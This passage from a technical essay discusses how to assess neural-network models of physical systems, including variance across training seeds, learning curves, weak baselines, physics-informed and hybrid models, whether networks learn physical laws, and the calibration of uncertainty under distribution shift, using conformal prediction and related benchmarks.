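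The real warehouse shipped 650 orders. Seed 2's forecast was close, but the company couldn't have known to trust it, especially since seed 2 had the worst test error of the five. The average forecast, 778, was a fifth too high. But the company would have learned that it couldn't answer the question from its logs alone, while it still had time to rent some robots and test it.

Five runs can also miss a problem. If one training run in five produces a bad model, the chance that five runs are all good is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. After five good runs, a team can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of runs would go wrong. Fifty good runs would lower that limit to 6%.

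### Recent measurements of seed variance

The random seed affects some properties of a model much more than others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out a wrong answer after any small change to the input. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8%, and the best and worst models were 83% apart. The paper cites an earlier study in which the accuracy of 50 image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a range of 0.5%. Each proof is valid for its own model, but a developer who reports the certified robustness of only one model may have had a lucky seed.

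Several newer results also show stable test scores and unstable behaviour elsewhere. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the initial weights and the order of the training examples separately and found that they matter about equally. Changing either one did not affect accuracy on familiar data, but often moved accuracy on unfamiliar data by 10% or more, and by over 90% in the most extreme case. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar data was much smaller in *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach. Over three seeds, the students' test accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points on familiar material and 2.6 on unfamiliar.

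*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats reseeding as the control condition for any comparison of training methods, since it measures how much results differ when only the seed changes. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar people usually quote, which reflects only the choice of test questions. Ranking two models means very little if they differ by less than the variation between seeds.

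*PolyPythias* (2025) provides the best counter-evidence. It reports that in language models of five sizes, each trained with ten seeds, performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is reassuring about the properties it measured, but it doesn't contradict the other results, in which standard measurements were usually stable too.

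### Learning curves as convergence evidence

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. Scaling laws extend the idea to large models, with fitted formulas that relate error to data, model size and computing power. Many learning curves roughly follow

*e*(*n*) = *e*_∞ + *a n*^(−*α*)

where *n* is the number of examples, *e*_∞ is the error that remains however much data the team adds, and *α* plays the part of the order of convergence.

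Suppose a network's error is 8.0 with 1,000 examples, 5.0 with 4,000 and 3.5 with 16,000. The error fell by 3.0 and then by 1.5, so each fourfold increase in data halves the improvement. This gives *α* = ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5, the same exponent as for the standard error of a mean. If this pattern continues, the remaining improvements would be 0.75, 0.375 and so on, which add up to 1.5, and the error would level off at 2.0. This is Richardson extrapolation with training examples in place of mesh cells. In this example, collecting more data can remove less than half of the present error, and the rest comes from noise, the network or the training.

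Jakeman and colleagues recommend such tests even where theory gives no expected rate, because evidence of convergence still makes a model more trustworthy. This evidence is weaker than what a solver provides, because the team fits *α* to its results instead of deriving it beforehand, so the curve may not reveal a bug. If the software silently dropped one of the inputs, the error would still fall smoothly but level off at a higher value. The curve also describes the error only on data like the training data. The warehouse network's error would have fallen smoothly with each extra month of logs, while its forecast for 60 robots stayed as arbitrary as before.

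Developers usually fit a scaling law to small models and extrapolate to the large one they plan to train, so they typically have only one run with which to check the forecast. Comparing that run's average error with the forecast would expose a badly failed run. However, a good match shows only that the average error was about as expected, not which of many equally good models the run produced.

### Checking each answer

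When a network solves known equations, one can check every answer it gives instead of verifying the network. Dovelos built a small program that does this for the electrode problem. It takes a proposed voltage field and a proposed current, confirms that they satisfy the boundary conditions and conserve charge, and computes bounds that must contain the true impedance. The calculation doesn't depend on how the fields were produced, so the program works for both a conventional solver and a network.

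The usefulness of the bounds depended on the network's design. For networks that only predicted how to combine solution shapes computed in advance, the bounds were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and 0.3% to 25% wide outside it. A common statistical method, which sets error ranges from past cases and is designed to be right 90% of the time, failed on all 14 tests outside the training range. Networks that predicted the voltage at every point without this restriction had correct bounds, but these were too wide to be useful because small errors at neighbouring points can imply a large error in the field between them. These results cover one steady, linear problem, and the checker's own author ran the tests. The bounds also don't show whether the equations describe a real heart.

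Other researchers work with the residual, the amount by which a network's output fails to satisfy the equation. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) presents a framework for turning residuals into verified statements about neural solvers. *Learn and Verify* (2026) trains networks to bracket the true solution from above and below, then checks the brackets rigorously. For a simple growth equation and a tolerance of about 0.03, a three-layer network's success rate rose from 45% after 100 training passes to 99% after 300. Without such a proof, a low residual isn't enough to show that a solution is accurate. *Inverted model selection* describes a case in which the network with the lower residual had the worse solution.

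All these methods need an equation to check against. A model trained on dashcam footage has none, so only the retraining tests apply to it.

### Weak baselines

People who replace a conventional solver with a network usually want speed, and published claims about speed are often wrong. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for papers that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to do better than the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

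A fair comparison between a network and a conventional method must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be efficient. Many papers broke the first requirement by timing a network against the very accurate solver that had generated its training data. That solver could have run much faster on a coarser mesh, with an error as large as the network's. Coarsening the mesh can make a solver orders of magnitude faster, so a speedup measured this way doesn't show that the network is faster at equal accuracy.

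McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the conventional method now beat the network. In one of the other three, a claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold. They also found signs that researchers leave out negative results. Of 232 abstracts that reported experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

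The review covers only fluid problems, and its search ended in April 2023, so its rate doesn't cover newer papers or other fields. Its first rule amounts to requiring solution verification, because comparing two methods at equal accuracy means estimating the error of both. An assessor who reads that a network is a thousand times faster than a conventional solver should ask how large the network's error is and how long the solver would take to reach the same accuracy.

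### One large model, trained once

Retraining a warehouse network takes little compute, but retraining the largest models takes too much, and developers typically train them once. The public evidence on repeated training comes from much smaller models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) used the PolyPythias models, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and included only five of the ten seeds to save compute.

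Developers can more easily repeat the last stage, fine-tuning, but this shows only part of the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, especially in how strongly they associated jobs with gender. A developer who fine-tuned one pretrained model a hundred times would therefore miss the differences between pretraining runs.

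For a model trained once, assessors can still test the training software, run the whole procedure at small scale and stress-test the finished model. The stress tests give direct evidence about the model people will use, and for a thoroughly tested behaviour it hardly matters what another seed would have produced. For untested behaviours, assessors cannot determine whether the behaviour comes from the data or the seed, nor can they measure the sampling or optimization error of the single large run. Stress tests of a smaller or earlier version cannot fill this gap, because D'Amour and colleagues found that the results describe the particular model tested, not the training method.

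Level 3 would be hard to justify for such a model's code and solution evaluation, because PCMM requires independent review of detailed evidence at that level and reviewers would have no second run to examine.

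## What can stand in for physics fidelity?

A learned model can get part of the benefit of physics fidelity from constraints, from known equations that do some of the predicting, or from evidence that it has learned the right relationships by itself. That benefit is a reason to expect good predictions beyond the data. Suppose an engineer has timed a pendulum only on swings of up to 10 degrees. She can work out from the equation of motion that the period will be about 7% longer at 60 degrees. A curve fitted to her measurements would be almost flat, and she would have no warning that it fails at larger angles.

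### Penalties and exact constraints

The usual way to add physics to a neural network is to penalise it during training for breaking a known law:

*L* = *L*_data + *λ* *L*_physics

*L*_data is the error on the training data. *L*_physics is the average squared residual of the equation at a set of sample points, and *λ* sets its weight. Dissanayake and Phan-Thien pioneered the idea, and Raissi and co-workers later coined the name physics-informed neural networks, according to *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022).

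Training can trade a penalty off against the data. Suppose 10 litres of water a second flow into a pipe junction, but a faulty meter shows only 9 flowing out. A model that predicts the outflow *s* by minimising (*s* − 9)² + *λ*(*s* − 10)² will settle on

*s* = (9 + 10*λ*)/(1 + *λ*)

which is 9.5 for *λ* = 1 and 9.9 for *λ* = 9. It never quite reaches 10, so the model always loses a little water.

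A network can also have a small penalty when its answer is completely wrong. The equation *u*′ = *u*(1 − *u*) describes a population growing towards a limit of 1. If *u* starts at 0.01, it passes 0.99 by time 10. A network that outputs 0 at all times satisfies the equation exactly, because an empty population never grows. It misses the starting value by only 0.01, so its total loss is 0.0001, but its forecast for time 10 is too low by more than 0.99.

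Such failures happen in practice. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) found that these networks learned relatively trivial problems but easily failed on slightly harder ones involving convection, reaction and diffusion. The networks were large enough to represent the solutions, but the penalty made the loss very hard to minimise. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) adds that high-order derivatives in the equations amplify the noise in a network's early predictions, which contaminates the training gradients. *A Critical Review of Physics-Informed Machine Learning Applications in Subsurface Energy Systems* (2023) also lists difficulties with sharp fronts, high-frequency signals and problems that combine several physical processes.

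Researchers still disagree about the cause. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that the failed networks were still converging to the true solution, and that training stopped too early because the arithmetic was too imprecise. If so, the remedy is to compute with more digits, as conventional solvers do.

Instead of penalising violations, engineers can design a network that cannot commit them. For a fluid of constant density moving in two dimensions, the network outputs a single quantity *ψ*(*x*, *y*), called the stream function, and the software computes the two velocities from it:

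*u* = ∂*ψ*/∂*y*, *v* = −∂*ψ*/∂*x*

Mass conservation requires ∂*u*/∂*x* + ∂*v*/∂*y* = 0. Here the two terms always cancel, whatever the weights and however strange the input.

Even so, the network can predict the wrong flow. For a thick liquid moving slowly between two parallel plates one unit apart, with average speed *U*, the correct stream function is *U*(3*y*² − 2*y*³), where *y* is the distance from one plate. The speed is then 6*Uy*(1 − *y*), which is zero at the plates and 1.5*U* in the middle. A badly trained network might output *ψ* = *Uy*, which gives the speed *U* everywhere. Both flows conserve mass exactly and carry the same amount of liquid, but the network's flow is a third too slow in the middle. Friction at a plate depends on how steeply the speed rises next to it, so the network predicts no friction, which would mean the channel needs no pump.

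The missing law here is the balance of forces. An exact constraint therefore supports extrapolation only for the quantity it fixes. At ten times the speed, the liquid might become turbulent and its profile would change, but as much would still flow out as in. The network's other predictions are still interpolation from its training data. A training penalty doesn't guarantee even the conserved total in new conditions, because training checked the equation only at the sample points. An assessor scoring the physics of a constrained network should therefore ask for a list of the laws that hold exactly, those that training only encouraged, and the relevant ones that the team left out.

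### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps the equations that people trust and learns the rest. One form is the universal differential equation:

d*u*/d*t* = *f*(*u*) + NN(*u*)

Here *u* is the state of the system, *f* contains the known equations and NN is a neural network. During training, a solver runs the whole equation forward, the software compares the result with data, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights, often along with the unknown constants in *f*.

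In the epidemic model that Acquesta uses, the missing piece is quarantine. Let *S*, *I*, *R* and *Q* be the shares of the population who are susceptible, infected, recovered and quarantined. In a simplified version where nobody leaves quarantine, the equations are

d*S*/d*t* = −*βSI*

d*I*/d*t* = *βSI* − *γI* − *q*(*u*)*I*

d*R*/d*t* = *γI*

d*Q*/d*t* = *q*(*u*)*I*

where *β* is the transmission rate, *γ* is the recovery rate and the network supplies only *q*, the rate at which infected people enter quarantine. The four right-hand sides add up to zero, so the model conserves the population exactly.

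Acquesta grants that such corrections can reduce the error from missing terms, but warns that the network adds its own uncertainties. She lists five sources of uncertainty that have to be combined.

| Source of uncertainty | In the epidemic model | Present without the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the known equations | The values of *β* and *γ* | Yes |
| Network parameters | Different weights may fit the same case counts | No |
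| Network architecture | Its size, and whether its input is the state or the date | No |
| Numerical error in the network | Training may stop in a local minimum | No |
| Form of the model | Age groups, households and whatever else is still missing | Yes |

The network can also make the first source worse. Suppose a health agency knows that *β* = 0.3 per day but has only counts of infected people. As in the earlier epidemic example, early counts determine only the growth rate, which here is *β* − *γ* − *q*. This rate is 10% a day with *γ* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.10, and also with *γ* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.15. If the government ends quarantine, *q* drops to zero, and infections grow at 20% a day in the first case and 25% in the second. After two weeks of growth at these rates, the second forecast is twice as high as the first. Counts of people in quarantine would distinguish the two cases. In a Bayesian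 study of the epidemic model, Acquesta found correlations between parameters.

The choice of input matters too. If the network takes the date as its input, it has to extrapolate for every forecast, because it has never trained on future dates. A network that takes the number of infected people instead can keep working as long as that number stays within the range it trained on and people keep responding to that number in the same way.

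A hybrid therefore supports extrapolation when the known equations determine how the prediction changes under the new conditions and the network's inputs stay within their training range. Outside that range, the learned term can make the forecast wrong even if the rest of the equation is sound. A team can test how much this matters by replacing the network's output with other plausible values and measuring how much the forecast changes. Acquesta also suggests a safer use for these models, as fast substitutes for detailed stochastic simulations, such as those that track individual people. Analysts could then rerun the simulation wherever they doubted the hybrid, but they would still have to show that the simulation was credible.

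### Sandia's explainability levels

When a network contains no equations, assessors may try to find out what relationships it uses. Goode and colleagues propose four rows of requirements for this.

| Requirement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for using a black-box model | None needed | The team partly answers why a more complex model is better | The team answers | The team answers rigorously |
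| Explanations | None | Some, local or global | Both kinds, applied and assessed | Both kinds, comprehensively applied and assessed |
| Review | Judgement only | Informal, within the institution | Formal, by people outside the team | Independent, by people outside the institution |
| Assumptions that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | The team relies on them | Many strong ones | Some | No significant ones |

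Under the first row, teams may use black-box models but must justify the extra complexity when the stakes are high. The obvious justification is higher accuracy on test data, which is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

The second row distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. Goode and colleagues warn that explanations are approximations. For example, a common kind of local explanation fits a straight line to the model's output around one input. If a network has correctly learned that the force pulling a pendulum back is proportional to sin *θ*, the line around *θ* = 0 will show a force proportional to *θ*. That is nearly right for small swings but 21% too high at 60 degrees. The explanation leaves out the feature that makes large swings slower, even though the network has learned it. A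 simple explanation can also hide a mistake in the network.

The third row closely follows PCMM's requirements for peer review. The fourth comes nearest to physics fidelity, since a model shown to use the right relationships would deserve some trust in new conditions. But Goode and colleagues note that this row depends on the soundness of the explanation techniques, which have no agreed standards. In March 2025, they still described the literature on assessing explanations as growing slowly.

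These techniques also have trouble with engineering data. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, report that standard methods often struggle with strongly correlated inputs and with systems that change over time. For example, if every simulation in a training set used the same wing size and air properties, speed and Reynolds number would always rise together, and a network could rely on either one. An explanation method that varied only the speed would test the network on combinations absent from its training data, and could report an effect that would not occur in real flight.

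Explanations of this kind support expert review but nothing stronger. A glaciologist who learned that a network ignored the friction under the ice would have good grounds for rejecting it, but a sensible-looking explanation would not give her comparable grounds for trusting its forecast for 2100.

### Do accurate models learn the law?

Researchers can test more directly whether a model has learned physics when they already know the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The model predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

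Then they checked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². They fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that had learned the law should need few examples. Its force predictions were poor. They next applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples of solar systems, and each sample gave a different formula. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs produced the correct law every time.

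A more general version of the test, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a network on many small artificial datasets whose answers depend only on the true state of the system. If the network has learned to represent that state, it should then make similar predictions for situations that share a state and different predictions for situations that don't. The orbit network did neither reliably. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a network trained on the board game Othello to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but still produced one with the right legal moves. It had apparently kept only the information it needed for its original task of predicting the next move. Networks that did better on the probe also adapted better to new questions about the board, which gives assessors some reason to care about the result.

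In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't compute distances well enough to recover a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then tried to calculate physical quantities from the network's internal activity with a linear formula.

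| Past positions available | How well the force could be read off (*R*²) | How well the shape of the ellipse could be read off (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network predicted motion from forces, as in Newton's approach. Given 100, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as in Kepler's. The ellipse-fitting version predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise, so anyone choosing by test error would have picked it. But if a spacecraft briefly fired its engine, two positions after the burn would be enough to determine the new orbit, while a fit to the last 100 would mix the old and new orbits for a long time.

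Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would generalise better to radically new situations, but they didn't test this. Their method also requires researchers to know in advance which quantities to look for. It can confirm that a network contains Newton's force, but nobody has a law to look for in a model of traffic or crowds.

### Physical consistency in video models

Video models are the learned world models furthest from any equation, and researchers now measure their physics instead of asking viewers whether a clip looks right. The difficulty is that a generated video has no known scale or frame rate. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, get around this by putting two objects in each scene. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together, however large the ramps are. If *a* and *b* are two measured quantities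 that ought to be equal, the video's score is

1 − |*a* − *b*|/(|*a*| + |*b*|)

A video in which one block takes twice as long as the other still scores 0.67. None of the six generators tested averaged more than 0.42 over eight phenomena, although all scored around 0.8 on a standard measure of visual quality. Google's Omni scored 0.85 on the sliding blocks, but no model exceeded 0.08 on collisions. The collision score was the share of scenes with the distances in the right order. Larger versions of two model families did better overall but slightly worse on collisions.

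*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers more of physics, with 40 tasks that include optics, melting and magnetism. The best of eight models, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. Every model scored above 93 on water settling to the same height in connected vessels, where little has to move. On free fall, every video passed the check for visual consistency, but the average score was 26.61. Passing that check is worth at least 12 points, so the videos can have averaged at most about 17 out of 100 on the physics alone.

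These results also count against relying on reviewers who only watch the videos. Gao and colleagues found that human annotators ranked pairs of videos the same way, counting ties, only 57% of the time. In Thozhiyoor and colleagues' tests, the best vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images and video, correctly judged whether a scene obeyed the law in about two-thirds of cases, compared with half for guessing. A single overall grade also doesn't show which physical laws a model handles badly, so *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) had people score eight models on 13 laws separately.

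*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that video generators don't enforce physical laws, though they capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour. It suggests combining them with simulation engines as one way to address this.

The best evidence that a video model can nevertheless learn a physical law comes from a much narrower experiment. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six existing video models on 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling, with no equation in the loss. None of the models produced a normal swing beforehand. Afterwards, all six reproduced the pendulum's resonance, and five also reproduced the longer period of large swings, although that effect accounted for less than 1% of the motion in the training clips. To rule out copying, Li and colleagues replaced the opening two seconds with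 a swing whose period did not depend on amplitude. The effect shrank only a little and then recovered.

They also tested lamps shorter and longer than any in training. The best model, Wan, swung them at roughly the right pace, one that matched a lamp within about 6% of the true length. Two smaller networks trained from scratch on the same clips had about half Wan's error on familiar cases but extrapolated worse. The pace of their swings matched a lamp outside the training range, on the correct side, in at most 18 of 36 trials, while Wan's did in all 36.

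The learned law was fragile in other ways. When clips started from a single still image of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only Wan usually got the period right, and two other models left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air. A version of Wan that also learned to simulate a rocking block reproduced less than a third of the speed the block should lose when it hits the floor.

So a measured law supports extrapolation in the direction someone has tested. Li and colleagues' results give a reason to trust Wan's predictions for a lamp somewhat longer than those in its training set, but not for a collision. For a general video generator with the scores above, even interpolation is doubtful wherever the answer depends on timing or distance.

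### Is good prediction enough?

Many engineers would say that a model need not represent physics at all if it predicts well within a stated domain, and they have a strong case. Designers have long used formulas fitted to wind-tunnel data rather than derived from theory, and the ellipse-fitting network predicted ordinary orbits better than the one that computed forces. If a factory runs the same process every day and monitors its inputs, checking whether the network represents the physics of the process adds very little to a good set of independent tests.

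The reply depends on stating the domain correctly, which takes some knowledge of the physics. An engineer might certify a pendulum model for lengths of 0.8 to 1.5 metres but forget to limit the size of the swing. The model would then fail at 60 degrees even though every listed input was in range. In the withheld-cyclone experiment, winter storms hid a similar gap in the pressure data.

It also doesn't help people who have to make predictions outside the domain. Acquesta lists extrapolation beyond the available data, sparse data and high consequences among the needs that set Sandia apart from industry and academia. The forecasts for the Humboldt Glacier in 2100 and for 60 warehouse robots are also extrapolations.

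PCMM can accommodate both sides, because each project sets the level it requires. If the context of use lies entirely within a well-chosen, well-tested domain, the project can accept level 0 on physics. If the decision depends on conditions beyond that domain, the team should name the relationship it expects to hold there and show that the model's predictions still followed it in conditions withheld from training.

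## When does a neural network's stated uncertainty count as evidence?

A network's stated uncertainty is itself one of the model's predictions, so it counts as evidence only after someone has compared it with real outcomes in the conditions where people will use the network.

Sandia's table for machine learning keeps the uncertainty quantification element unchanged. The element's underlying question still applies, but its levels are harder to apply. Level 2 of the 2007 row requires analysts to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, and nobody has a reliable way to do this for a neural network. Sandia's own researchers treat the subject as unfinished. In *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Surrogates for Scientific Applications* (August 2025), Safta, Sargsyan and Robbe invited new work on estimating a learned model's uncertainty and carrying it through to the results people need.

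### What each method measures

A network's uncertainty comes from noise in its data as well as from the errors described earlier, which arise from a finite sample, random training and a model of the wrong form. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) give a similar list in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, but list extrapolation separately. They warn that these sources are rarely independent, so analysts can usually measure only their combined effect.

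Four methods are in common use:

- A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five or ten, trained on the same data with different seeds. Each network outputs a prediction and an estimate of the noise around it. The ensemble's uncertainty combines the average noise with the spread of the predictions.
- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Exact calculation is intractable, so analysts approximate it. One cheap approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random neurons each time the network makes a prediction and measures how much the output varies.
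- A Gaussian process isn't a neural network, but engineers often use one for the same jobs. It assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Its intervals widen away from the data.
- Conformal prediction takes any finished model and sets the width of its intervals from its errors on held-out data.

| Method | Data noise | Finite sample | Training randomness | Wrong model form |
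|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Yes | No, since all members share one dataset | Yes | No |
| Approximate Bayesian network | Yes | Partly | Often only around one training result | No |
| Gaussian process | Yes, often as one constant level | Yes, if the kernel suits the problem | Hardly applies | No |
| Conformal prediction | Only in the total | Only in the total | Only in the total | Only in the total |

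The gap in the ensemble's row is easy to overlook because people often treat an ensemble's spread as a measure of everything the model doesn't know. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured the gap on an artificial problem. They trained ten networks on each of 20 separately generated datasets to measure how much predictions vary with both the data and the random seed. The spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble reflected only the variation from the seed. The other methods they tried, including ensembles whose members train on different resamples of one dataset, also gave estimates that were too low.

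Different methods can also give quite different intervals for the same predictions. Wu and colleagues trained networks on measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor where technicians irradiate copper wires to measure how the flow of neutrons varies along each fuel assembly. An ensemble, a Bayesian network and a dropout network all predicted this variation well, but the ensemble gave the narrowest 95% intervals, the Bayesian network wider ones, and the dropout network the widest. Wu and colleagues suspect that the ensemble understates the uncertainty where measurements vary a lot and that dropout overstates it where measurements are stable.

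They also ran an artificial test with a known answer, in which the noise was ten times larger in the middle of the range than at the ends. The ensemble's bands followed this pattern closely. Dropout, the Gaussian process and the simplest form of conformal prediction gave bands of nearly constant width, too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle. This favours the ensemble on a problem with plenty of data everywhere. The same ranking may not hold at SAFARI-1, where past control rod positions cover only about 100 of the possible 600 millimetres, and do so unevenly.

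### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, its 90% intervals should contain the true value in 90% of cases. To measure this, an assessor runs the model on cases with known outcomes that played no part in training, then calculates the coverage, which is the share of outcomes inside the intervals. The assessor does this for several stated probabilities and compares each with its observed coverage. Small tests are imprecise. With 100 independent cases and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

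A model could achieve exactly 90% coverage with useless intervals by giving an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and a wrong one the tenth time. Assessors therefore need to check width as well as coverage. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) combines the two using the Winkler score, for which lower is better. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. An interval 10 units wide that misses by 2 units scores 90, while an interval 20 units wide that contains the true value scores 20.

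### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the only one of the four methods with a coverage guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being right. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model *f* on the training set only, then leave it fixed.
3. For each of the *n* calibration cases, compute the error |*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*)|.
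4. Choose the miss rate *α* that users can accept. Sort the errors and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error *q*.
5. For a new input *x*, state the interval *C*(*x*) = [*f*(*x*) − *q*, *f*(*x*) + *q*].

The guarantee, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves in a few lines, is

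P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

It holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition.

Suppose the warehouse company from the earlier example has 99 calibration errors and accepts *α* = 0.1. Then *k* = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the interval. If that error is 20 centimetres, every interval is the predicted position plus or minus 20 centimetres. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This guarantee holds however good or bad the network is, but a bad network gets a wider interval.

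The size of the calibration set limits the coverage a team can guarantee with a finite interval. For 99.9% coverage, *k* would be 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the interval becomes infinite. The team would need at least 999 errors.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), the true coverage for one calibration set follows a beta distribution, here Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 points, so about 6% of teams that followed the procedure correctly would have true coverage below 85%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

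Most importantly for safety, the guarantee holds on average over cases, not for each one. Suppose the intervals contain the true position 97% of the time in open aisles, which make up 90% of the cases, but only 27% of the time at crossings, which make up the other 10%. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%, which meets the guarantee even though the intervals usually miss the true position at crossings. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case except by giving intervals that contain every possible value.

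### Coverage when conditions change

With 60 robots, crossings might make up 40% of the cases. Even if coverage in each place stayed the same, overall coverage would fall to 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 27% = 69%. The calibration cases and the new ones are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Older benchmarks gave little indication of how much this matters in engineering. In 2019, Ovadia and co-workers tested classifiers on artificially corrupted inputs, and deep ensembles became a standard baseline. In 2023, Dewolf and co-workers compared methods for numerical predictions and found that conformal calibration restored the target coverage. But they split their data randomly, so the test conditions matched the training conditions.

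Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under more realistic changes. Under a soft shift, the test cases lean towards one end of a range but still overlap with the training data. Under a hard shift, the training data contain little or nothing like the test cases. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old has to predict the strength of older concrete, and one trained on a power plant's cooler hours has to predict its output in the hottest quarter. Every method's intervals were meant to cover 95% of cases.

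| Method | Coverage, same conditions | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width under hard shift, as a share of the target's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Split conformal, around a tree-based model | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
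| Conformal, around a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |

Under a soft shift, coverage looks tolerable on average but is weaker in some subgroups. The ensemble covered 91% of cases overall and 81% in its worst subgroup. Under a hard shift, every method that always gave an interval fell far short on coverage, and the researchers detected no consistent difference in interval quality.

The Gaussian process did comparatively well by giving very wide intervals. On data from a ship's gas turbine, the intervals from one kernel covered every case but were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Tuning on the training data selected a different kernel, which reduced coverage to 80%. On data about heating in buildings, a similar change of kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%. The training data did not indicate which kernel would do better outside their range.

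The ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they were more useful because they were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets. An operator could use them to decide which predictions to check first, but not to set a safety margin.

Weighted conformal prediction tries to correct for a shift by giving more weight to calibration errors from conditions like the new ones. If crossings rose from 10% to 40% of the cases, each error at a crossing would count four times as much. When too few calibration cases resemble the new one, the interval becomes infinite. This happened in 85% of the hard-shift cases, and in 98% where the model had to extrapolate. An infinite interval is appropriate when the data can't settle the question, but it leaves the user without a prediction. The finite intervals can also be unreliable. On the concrete data, the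 method produced them for only about eight cases per run, and they contained the true value in 67% of those cases.

Weighting also can't correct a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. In one dataset, from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street, models were trained on readings from before December. The winter inputs resembled the earlier ones, but the weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed how they related to the outputs. In a detailed run, the Gaussian process's intervals covered only 69% to 74% of hours in each month from December to March. They had done well on held-out hours from the earlier period, so a coverage check in November would not have revealed the problem.

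The benchmark shows that good coverage on a random test set is weak evidence for any use that involves extrapolation. It used small networks on tables of numbers, with at most about 45,000 rows, so it doesn't show what coverage a large video model would have.

### Uncertainty over many steps

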